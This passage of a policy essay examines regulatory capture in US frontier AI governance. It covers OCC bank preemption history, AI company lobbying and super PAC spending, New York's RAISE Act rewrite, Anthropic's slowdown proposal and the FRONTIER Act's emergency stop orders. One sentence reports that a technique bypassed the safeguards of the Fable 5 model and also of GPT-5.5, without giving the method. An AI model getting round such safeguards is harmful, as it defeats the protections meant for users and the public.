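The 2004 rule meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It moved policy toward what national banks wanted, and the loan studies suggest that some borrowers suffered. It is harder to show that the banks caused the change. The OCC's fees gave it a motive, but its officials may have sincerely believed in uniform rules.

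The evidence on charters is also mixed. GAO found that fewer than 2% of banks switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004, and that the rule's effect on their choices was hard to isolate. But one large bank can matter more to a regulator's budget than hundreds of small ones, and JPMorgan and HSBC both moved to national charters in 2004.

Banks could also choose among federal regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions and was also funded by fees, had exempted them from state lending laws in 1996. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to that agency in 2007 after the OCC and the Federal Reserve became more critical of its lending, as Agarwal and colleagues recount. Washington Mutual, which the agency also supervised, collapsed the next year in the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the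 failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the agency and the FDIC. Giving authority to the federal government doesn't prevent companies from shopping for a regulator if there are several federal agencies to choose from.

### What Congress changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and limited the power of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to preempt state law. A state consumer finance law now generally applies to a national bank unless it discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their exercise of federal powers. The Supreme Court had adopted the second part of this test in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* in 1996 (discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*). The OCC must decide case by case which laws fail the test and base its decisions on substantial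 evidence. The act also ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries.

The reversal was partial. OCC (2011) removed the broadest wording from its preemption rules but kept much of their substance. In May 2025 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state regulators, asked the OCC to rescind the rules. CSBS's *Executive Orders 14219 and 14267* argued that the rules did not follow Congress's instructions. The OCC replied that it would "continue to vigorously support and defend" preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Feds Seek to Preempt States' Financial Regulations* (2026).

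In April 2026 the OCC announced a new rule on the fees national banks can charge. The campaign group Demand Progress says in *OCC Interim Final Rule and Order on National Bank Fees and Preemption* (2026) that the rule would let banks set fees collectively through companies such as Visa and Mastercard. The next month, as more states considered limiting the card fees merchants pay, the head of the OCC said the agency would keep defending preemption in court (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC’s Gould defends agency actions on federal exemption, charter approvals*, 2026). Congress narrowed the agency's power in 2010, but the OCC and its critics still disagree about how far it extends.

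### What carries over to AI

Unlike a bank, a frontier developer can't choose its regulator by choosing a charter. If it moved its headquarters from California to Texas, New York's law would still cover a model that people used in New York. The fact that bank regulators have competed to be lenient is therefore a poor argument against state AI laws. AI is closer to the case in which the strictest rule governs. In that case, a federal ceiling makes it easier for developers to weaken the rules, unless the federal office is harder to win over than all the states together.

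However, the three states are less independent of one another than the example assumes. New York and Illinois copied most of the text of their laws from California's, so a company that influences California's law may get the same wording in the other two states without winning over their legislatures.

The finding about unemployment is especially worrying for California, where most frontier developers are based and provide jobs and tax revenue. If California's officials behave like state bank examiners, they may be most lenient during a downturn in the industry, when developers may also be most tempted to cut spending on safety. New York and Illinois depend less on these developers, so their laws offer some protection if California is lenient. A federal regulator would be less concerned with one state's economy, but a president who saw AI companies as vital to national growth could press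 it to be lenient too.

The results on training and experience support hiring skilled examiners at either level of government. They also weaken the case for relying on the states alone, since few states can afford a team that understands frontier models.

Fees would create less risk of capture for an AI regulator than for the OCC. Developers that pay a registration fee to New York, or to a new federal office, can't switch to a more lenient agency. The independent verification organizations in the July FRONTIER Act would face a risk closer to the OCC's, because the developers they assess could switch to another organization.

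The mortgage case is most useful as a warning about removing state rules before equally strong federal rules are in place. Ding and colleagues recommended a federal floor for mortgages, which would also cost the most to capture in the example above. If Congress chooses a ceiling for AI instead, it could at least copy the limits in Dodd-Frank by requiring the federal office to consider each state law separately and show evidence of a conflict before declaring that law preempted.

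## How developers have tried to shape AI rules

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, so developers have mostly tried to influence the legislators and governors who write the laws. Some critics say the largest developers exaggerate dangers to win rules that hurt smaller rivals and open-weight models, while others say developers and their investors seek preemption and make voluntary promises to avoid rules.

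*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the industry's methods. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Companies' high status and their influence over the media came up in seven interviews each. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

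These counts show how often experts mentioned a method, not how well it works. The interviews also predate the industry's large campaign groups. Researchers can now use public filings to measure lobbying and campaign money, but agenda-setting, the method experts mentioned most often, leaves no such record.

### Lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. These figures imply that each company spent a little over $1 million in the first half of 2025. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026)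 reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the most of any big technology company. Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobby on subjects such as privacy and taxes, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Nvidia's share is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined second-quarter spending at $3.17 million and reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But the watchdog group's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter, which would leave Nvidia with $2.9 million, nearly as much as the other two combined.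 The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. xAI's spending is even harder to compare because the company now belongs to SpaceX, which also lobbies on rockets and satellites.

Federal lobbying reports list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for. Anthropic outspent OpenAI and has publicly asked Congress for binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told a watchdog group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

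### Campaign money

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks and their results.

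Leading the Future and Public First fought their most expensive contest in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally on policy. Its spending may still have warned other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one aim of the spending.

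AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. So did most of the Republicans either network backed in close races. Democrats won across the country that night, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI policy. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could earn the winner's goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

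Other totals are larger because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Meta also set up its own super PACs for state elections in 2025. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent an estimated $474 million trying to keep Congress Republican, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026), but it is unclear how much that spending had to do with AI policy.

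### People who change sides

Several officials who make AI policy came from the industry or its investors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump chose as a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Musk led a government cost-cutting effort in early 2025 while he owned xAI. In June 2025 the Army made senior executives from Meta and OpenAI part-time officers to advise it on technology.

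Former government officials have also joined AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the testing office now known as CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became Meta's president in January 2026.

None of these moves proves that anyone received a favor. In banking, states whose examiners often left for financial companies were stricter than others. Nobody appears to have run a similar test for AI, and it would be hard to do with so few officials involved.

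### Expertise and draft laws

Governments rely on developers for access to models, as CAISI's voluntary agreements show, and developers also supply much of the text legislators work from. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed proposals for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposal for describing preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, it could override state laws before anyone had worked out how to test a model.

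Anthropic's proposal would require independent testing and let the government block or delay the release of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, also uses $1 billion in AI spending to define a large developer. Outsiders would need to see early drafts of the bill to tell whether its sponsors took that figure from Anthropic.

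### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is the best-documented case of a frontier AI law that changed while the industry was lobbying against it. The legislature passed it in June 2025 over the objections of two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the groups then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it.

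The bill's most demanding provision barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that people close to the talks didn't expect a veto but feared that Hochul would weaken the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can do this through "chapter amendments", changes negotiated with legislative leaders and the sponsors after a bill has passed.

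Several groups tried to influence Governor Hochul that fall. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, focused their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future publicly attacked one of the bill's authors and donated to Hochul's reelection campaign, according to San Francisco Public Press. A group that included technology companies and universities spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, according to FeedBagel's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened After Tech Companies and Universities Lobby*.

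In December, Hochul crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators resisted, and talks seemed to stall. City & State New York (2025) reported that the two sides then agreed to use the California text with a few changes to strengthen it. Hochul signed the act on December 19, and the amendments became law in March 2026.

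| | Passed in June 2025 | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's proposal | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds an unreasonable risk | May not release the model | No ban on release | No ban on release |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
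| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office with power to write detailed rules | No | No | Yes |

The industry got most of what it wanted. Hochul's proposal removed key provisions that technology companies had opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). But the legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office that can add requirements later. According to Fox News, Bores blamed Hochul's rewrite on pressure from big technology companies, yet he and his co-sponsor celebrated the signed act as a win over "millions in lobbying" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

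Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and a law that matched another state's was harder to attack as part of a patchwork. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, praised the signed act for this reason. Without records of the governor's meetings, outsiders can't tell how much of the change was due to lobbying.

San Francisco Public Press reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's text, softened it after industry lobbyists complained about early drafts. New York inherited those concessions when Hochul adopted the text.

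### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a federal law much stricter than any state law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who would work inside each company with an employee's access. It also proposed limits on how fast AI could improve itself and on the overall pace of development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block a model's training or release.

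David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would create fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but companies making many small custom models could not. He also objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

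His point about fixed costs is correct but limited. A $10 million audit would equal 2% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion. Many more companies could also cross the lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations, because the ten thousand chips that need about four months to perform 10^26 operations could reach it in less than two weeks.

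Few of the regulated companies would be small, however, if the law followed Anthropic's June proposal. A start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending would be exempt however much computing it used. Sacks's argument is more convincing for companies just above these financial thresholds, or if Congress dropped them and kept only the computing threshold.

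VandeHei and Allen reply differently, arguing that small models can also be dangerous. Safety advocates worry especially about open-weight models. But that argument supports part of Sacks's complaint, because a law addressing this danger would have to cover those models and perhaps smaller developers.

Amodei also opposes some protections that an established company might want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he would let states go further than federal law in most areas and keep developers liable for harm even if they had complied with AI legislation. His position on state law is hard to reconcile with the bill Anthropic had drafted a month earlier, which would have preempted SB 53.

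Anthropic's conduct also falls short of its proposal. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while its proposal calls for 60 to 90. The company can reasonably answer that it wants a law because it would lose business by waiting longer than its competitors. It also said the wait could grow, and it had delayed the training of its next model by six weeks.

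Some critics of Anthropic want strict regulation too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doesn't want the company that is winning it to design the rules. The details matter because a waiting period would preserve the leader's lead if every developer had to wait equally long, but could let rivals catch up if it applied only to the makers of the strongest models.

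### The antitrust suit

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published September 12, 2026, led to a lawsuit. Altman agreed with it within hours, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported its direction. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that includes xAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers called the executives' public support an illegal agreement among competitors. If four companies secretly agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers could pay the same price for less capable products.

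The subscribers face two legal obstacles. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Executives who publicly praise an essay have not clearly agreed to anything with one another.

The other obstacle is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking the government for a law, even if they want to harm a rival. Developers may therefore ask Congress together for a slowdown, although antitrust law still forbids them to agree on one privately.

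Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If the case goes far enough for the subscribers to demand internal documents, those documents could be better evidence of the companies' motives than their public statements.

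### Preemption and promises as an escape

Critics who accuse developers of avoiding rules can cite the industry's stated goals. Leading the Future campaigns for a national rulebook that overrides state laws. In 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state bills. Dayen accuses big technology companies of playing the federal and state governments against each other. He argues that they sought the Trump administration's help in blocking state AI rules, and that Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act threatened to make that help unnecessary.

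Sacks and others who want fewer rules say the courts can discipline developers instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he argued for product liability rather than a system of government approval. But Trump's December 2025 order had assigned Sacks to help prepare recommendations for Congress, and the resulting White House framework would weaken developers' liability under state law when other people misuse their models.

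Supporters of preemption may still sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would slow useful technology. An investor in many small AI companies has more reason to fear differing state laws than a developer with hundreds of lawyers does. The companies don't all take the same side, and several have made statements that conflicted with what they or their leaders did.

| | What the company or its leader has said | What the company or its leader has done |
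|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federal law should mostly be a floor | Funded Public First; drafted a bill that would preempt SB 53 |
| OpenAI | States should pass matching laws for Congress to build on | Its president funded a network that wants to override state laws |
| Google | Hassabis supported the call to slow down | Focused New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act |
| Meta | Zuckerberg called the September commitment "a start" | Did the same in New York; set up super PACs for state elections |
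| Nvidia | Governments should not restrict open models early | Lobbied Congress; sells chips to the people who run open models |
| xAI | Musk supported the call to slow down | Sued to block AI laws in Colorado and California |

The contrast is sharpest for OpenAI. The New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed RAISE Act. Six months later, the network that Brockman funds spent millions to defeat one of the legislators who wrote it. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted, but as the company's president he is not an ordinary donor. xAI's lawsuits don't strictly contradict Musk's statement, since he could want slower development and still object to a particular law. Nvidia's position fits its business, because every company that runs an open model needs chips.

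### How the accusations fare under the three-part test

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone alleging regulatory capture must show that the industry meant to turn policy away from the public interest and helped do so. For frontier AI, the public interest could be preventing catastrophes at a cost lower than the harm avoided.

The charge that large developers use fear to burden their rivals fails mainly because the laws passed so far haven't had that effect. The penalties in the state frontier laws don't apply to smaller developers, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could gain if a future law imposed high fixed costs on smaller companies or restricted open-weight models. But no public document shows that any of them proposed a rule for that purpose, and Anthropic's proposed financial thresholds would exempt most small rivals. Sacks is right that a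 law could favor large developers in this way, but he hasn't shown that one has.

The charge that the industry tries to escape rules has more evidence of intent behind it, because Leading the Future and its donors say they want lighter regulation. But they have had little success so far. The 2025 moratorium failed, three states have since enacted frontier laws, and Congress has not preempted any of them.

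The RAISE Act comes closest to meeting the test for capture. After companies and their trade groups lobbied against the bill, it lost a specific public protection, a ban on releasing models that a developer's own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. There is still no proof that the lobbying caused the change. Elected officials made the decision, which also weakens the case for calling it capture. New York's voters could judge Hochul in November 2026, when she was running for reelection, but few people choose a governor based on the wording of an AI law.

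## The case for and against federal oversight of frontier models

Whether the law should oversee frontier models is a separate question from whether the federal government should do it. President Trump prefers self-policing to oversight but wants a national standard to replace state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wants federal oversight, opposed the June House draft because it would have displaced too much state law.

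### Whether the law should oversee frontier models

Trump said in September 2026 that AI leaders "have to self-police", as Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it'*. The Associated Press article *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026) described founders and investors in San Francisco as "ebullient" about his position. Some libertarian writers defend a similar view called "permissionless innovation". As Bullock (2026) describes it, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

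The case for relying on existing law is strongest for ordinary harms. After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general cited consumer-protection law because the frontier laws gave them little to use. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a developer that caused a catastrophe probably couldn't pay for the damage. Existing law also gives officials no general right to learn about a danger before it hurts someone.

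Industry leaders also argue that rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, they had some success with this argument before Trump signed the June 2 executive order, which cut a planned 90-day review of new models to a voluntary 30 days. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, replies in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) that unpredictable government action does more damage. When Washington abruptly cuts off an American model, customers have a reason to switch to cheaper Chinese ones. Companies can plan for a scheduled review, and much of it could run alongside the testing they already do.

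Rasser adds that approval could help sales, as FedRAMP, a federal security program, did for cloud computing. That comparison has limits, since a cloud company without FedRAMP approval can still sell to everyone except federal agencies.

Open-weight models are a harder case, because a rule that requires a developer to monitor users or withdraw a model may amount to a ban on publishing weights. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't forbid publishing weights, but doing so can require a new risk assessment and report. Critics can fairly object that an American rule does nothing about weights a foreign company has already published.

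The Fable 5 order of June 2026 weakened the case against a statute by showing that the government might intervene without one. Bullock expects officials to keep handling dangerous models case by case, with doubtful legal authority, until Congress gives them a procedure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls on Congress to set standards and define a process. R Street fears that any later administration could use export controls against any developer it dislikes.

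Someone who opposes all oversight could draw the opposite lesson and ask Congress to take the power away by passing a short law providing that using a model over the internet is not an export. But in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

### Bullock's argument about capacity

Bullock's main reason for wanting federal oversight concerns the government's ability to regulate well in an emergency. Bullock sets it out in five steps:

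1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government would almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise and money than any state, and only it can realistically run complex national security projects.
4. An agency can't build the necessary skill in days or months.
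5. The federal government should therefore start building it now.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) combines this with a warning against overregulating in the short term. It proposes that the government prepare to act without yet imposing heavy rules. Even someone who doubts that today's models are very dangerous could accept this argument, because it requires only that the danger might grow faster than an agency can.

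The third step is strongest for work that depends on secrets. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know which technical details are already public and which are classified, and few state officials have access to classified information. The step is weaker for publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, which California already requires.

The conclusion justifies hiring experts, paying for tests and giving a federal office power to write rules. Some people also use it to argue for preempting state laws, but Congress could do all of this and leave every state law in place. Bullock accepts narrow preemption as a reasonable exchange for a strong federal system, but his five steps don't require it.

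#### Whether the federal government is building capacity

Federal capacity is still small. CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, according to Rasser, who says its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, also urges Congress to provide more money.

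The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, points out that the FRONTIER Act contains no appropriation. The act's registration fee wouldn't pay for testing. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as "working at cross-purposes with itself" on federal capacity because it is also cutting government institutions.

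Bullock replies that a statute would be worthwhile even if the current Commerce Secretary made little use of it, since a later one could use it quickly in a crisis. The history of two investigative boards supports him. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden's administration set up by executive order, lasted three years. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by statute, has investigated crashes for about sixty years.

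A statute protects an office from abolition better than it protects the office's leaders from being fired. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. Rasser wants a separate agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. But the Canary Institute essay notes that a June 2026 Supreme Court decision ended removal protections for agency officials, so the president might be able to fire those leaders too.

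### Effects across state lines

Another argument for a federal role is that a frontier model can cause harm outside the state that regulates its developer. A model trained in California could help someone attack a hospital in Ohio, which has no frontier AI law. A state that regulates a developer pays the full cost of its regulators, but most of the people it protects live elsewhere, so states may regulate too little.

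Critics of state laws worry that one state's rules will affect people in the rest of the country. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objects to state proposals that would affect developers "far beyond their borders". Representatives Evans and Langworthy complained that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator". People in Texas may have to use a model that was changed to comply with New York's rules, even though they can't vote for New York's legislators.

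If states do too little, a federal floor of minimum requirements is enough to solve the problem. The only complaint that supports a ceiling, which would block stricter state laws, is that one state's rules end up governing the other states. That complaint has limited force against current state laws, which mostly require disclosure and audits. It would be much stronger against a state law that banned a model or required developers to change how models answer.

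### The cost of complying with several state laws

Supporters of a single federal standard say it would save developers money, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the three state frontier laws' combined cost based on companies' actual spending. The available figures cover other laws or come from language models.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has produced several of these estimates. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions such as those in hiring. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The higher figure is $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the frontier laws. However, AB 1018 is a different kind of law from the frontier laws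 and would have applied to many ordinary businesses.

In AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart used a similar method for the RAISE Act, asking language models how many hours a developer would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. He had earlier compared the models' answers with official estimates for three AI bills and found that the models often gave similar initial costs but higher ongoing costs. This comparison is a weak check because the official figures were also predictions and may have been in the models' training data.

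Economists prepared a more conventional cost estimate for California's rules on privacy and automated decisions. Rinehart (2025) uses it in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* to warn that AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That total depends on how many businesses a law covers, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of laws whose main duties fall on a handful of developers.

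The saving from a single federal standard also depends on how much each additional state law adds to a developer's costs. Suppose the first state's law costs a developer $5 million a year, and New York and Illinois each add $1 million for registration, filings and legal advice. A single federal law with the same duties would save $2 million of the $7 million, because the developer would still have to write a framework, report incidents and pay for an audit. By comparison, training programs for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

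Companies may also reduce duplication themselves. In *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (S&P Global, 2026), a KPMG adviser says that most large companies build one AI program around international standards instead of a separate one for each state. He was describing companies in general, many of which use AI without developing it, but his account still suggests that the number of state laws is a poor measure of what companies spend on compliance.

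These estimates leave out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, so for now the cost argument for displacing them is weak. It would be stronger if states required approval or wrote incompatible audit rules.

### Reasons to keep the states involved

States have enacted three frontier AI laws, while Congress has enacted none. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and the ones that passed resemble what the industry was already doing. It treats these state experiments as a possible model for federal law. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) sees Illinois's audit law as a sign of a growing patchwork of state laws caused by federal inaction. Both views can be right, because legislators can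 learn from state experiments without wanting every state to have its own law.

Bullock worries that a federal law would fix the ideas of 2026 in place. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* proposes that Congress let states act first and then displace narrow groups of state laws over several years. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that it would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum rules for safety frameworks every year, so those rules could change without another act of Congress.

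The bill is much less flexible about which companies it covers, because the computing threshold could go up but not down. The federal duties might therefore not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing. The states couldn't fill the gap, because section 9 would bar new state rules on catastrophic risk for all AI developers, including those below the federal threshold.

The Canary Institute essay identifies another gap. If a developer persuaded a court that the federal disclosure rules violate the First Amendment, states could remain barred from regulating the subject even though no federal rule was left, because the bill doesn't say that section 9's preemption would end too. One sentence making the preemption depend on the federal duties would fix this.

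A single federal overseer could also favor some companies over others. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. R Street says the technique that bypassed Fable's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Rasser replies that the lack of a proper agency allowed this. A report from Amazon, which both invests in and competes with Anthropic, reached a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on it without publishing any independent check.

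Rasser goes too far when he says an agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture than the present system. Required written findings would make each decision harder to abuse. But an agency that reviewed every new frontier model would make many more decisions than the government does now, and each would give a company something to lobby for.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The power to stop a model is the strongest one in the proposals with a published text. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release, or its use inside the company. The bill text on Trahan's website sets out the procedure:

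- **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
- **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
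- **Final order.** The Secretary must now make a written finding, with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
- **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

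Anyone who violates an order that binds them could owe $10 million a day, ten times the bill's usual maximum. A person who violates it willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The required finding is less strict than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would only have to show that a material risk exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" to demand more, but Congress could settle the question by defining the word by when the harm is likely to happen.

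A finding could also rest on thin technical evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has already published relevant methods, so the department could avoid this duty by publishing none. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may ignore the advice, and also chooses the officer who runs the hearing.

Warnings may not reach the Secretary in time either. An independent verification organization (IVO) must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only "very large" developers, of which there are about five according to the Canary Institute essay, have to retain one. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident, so the essay slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives the government no investigative powers.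 For smaller developers, the government would depend mostly on what they chose to report.

An order would be least effective against open-weight models. It would cover modified versions of a model by default, but bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently could probably keep using them.

### Licensing and self-policing

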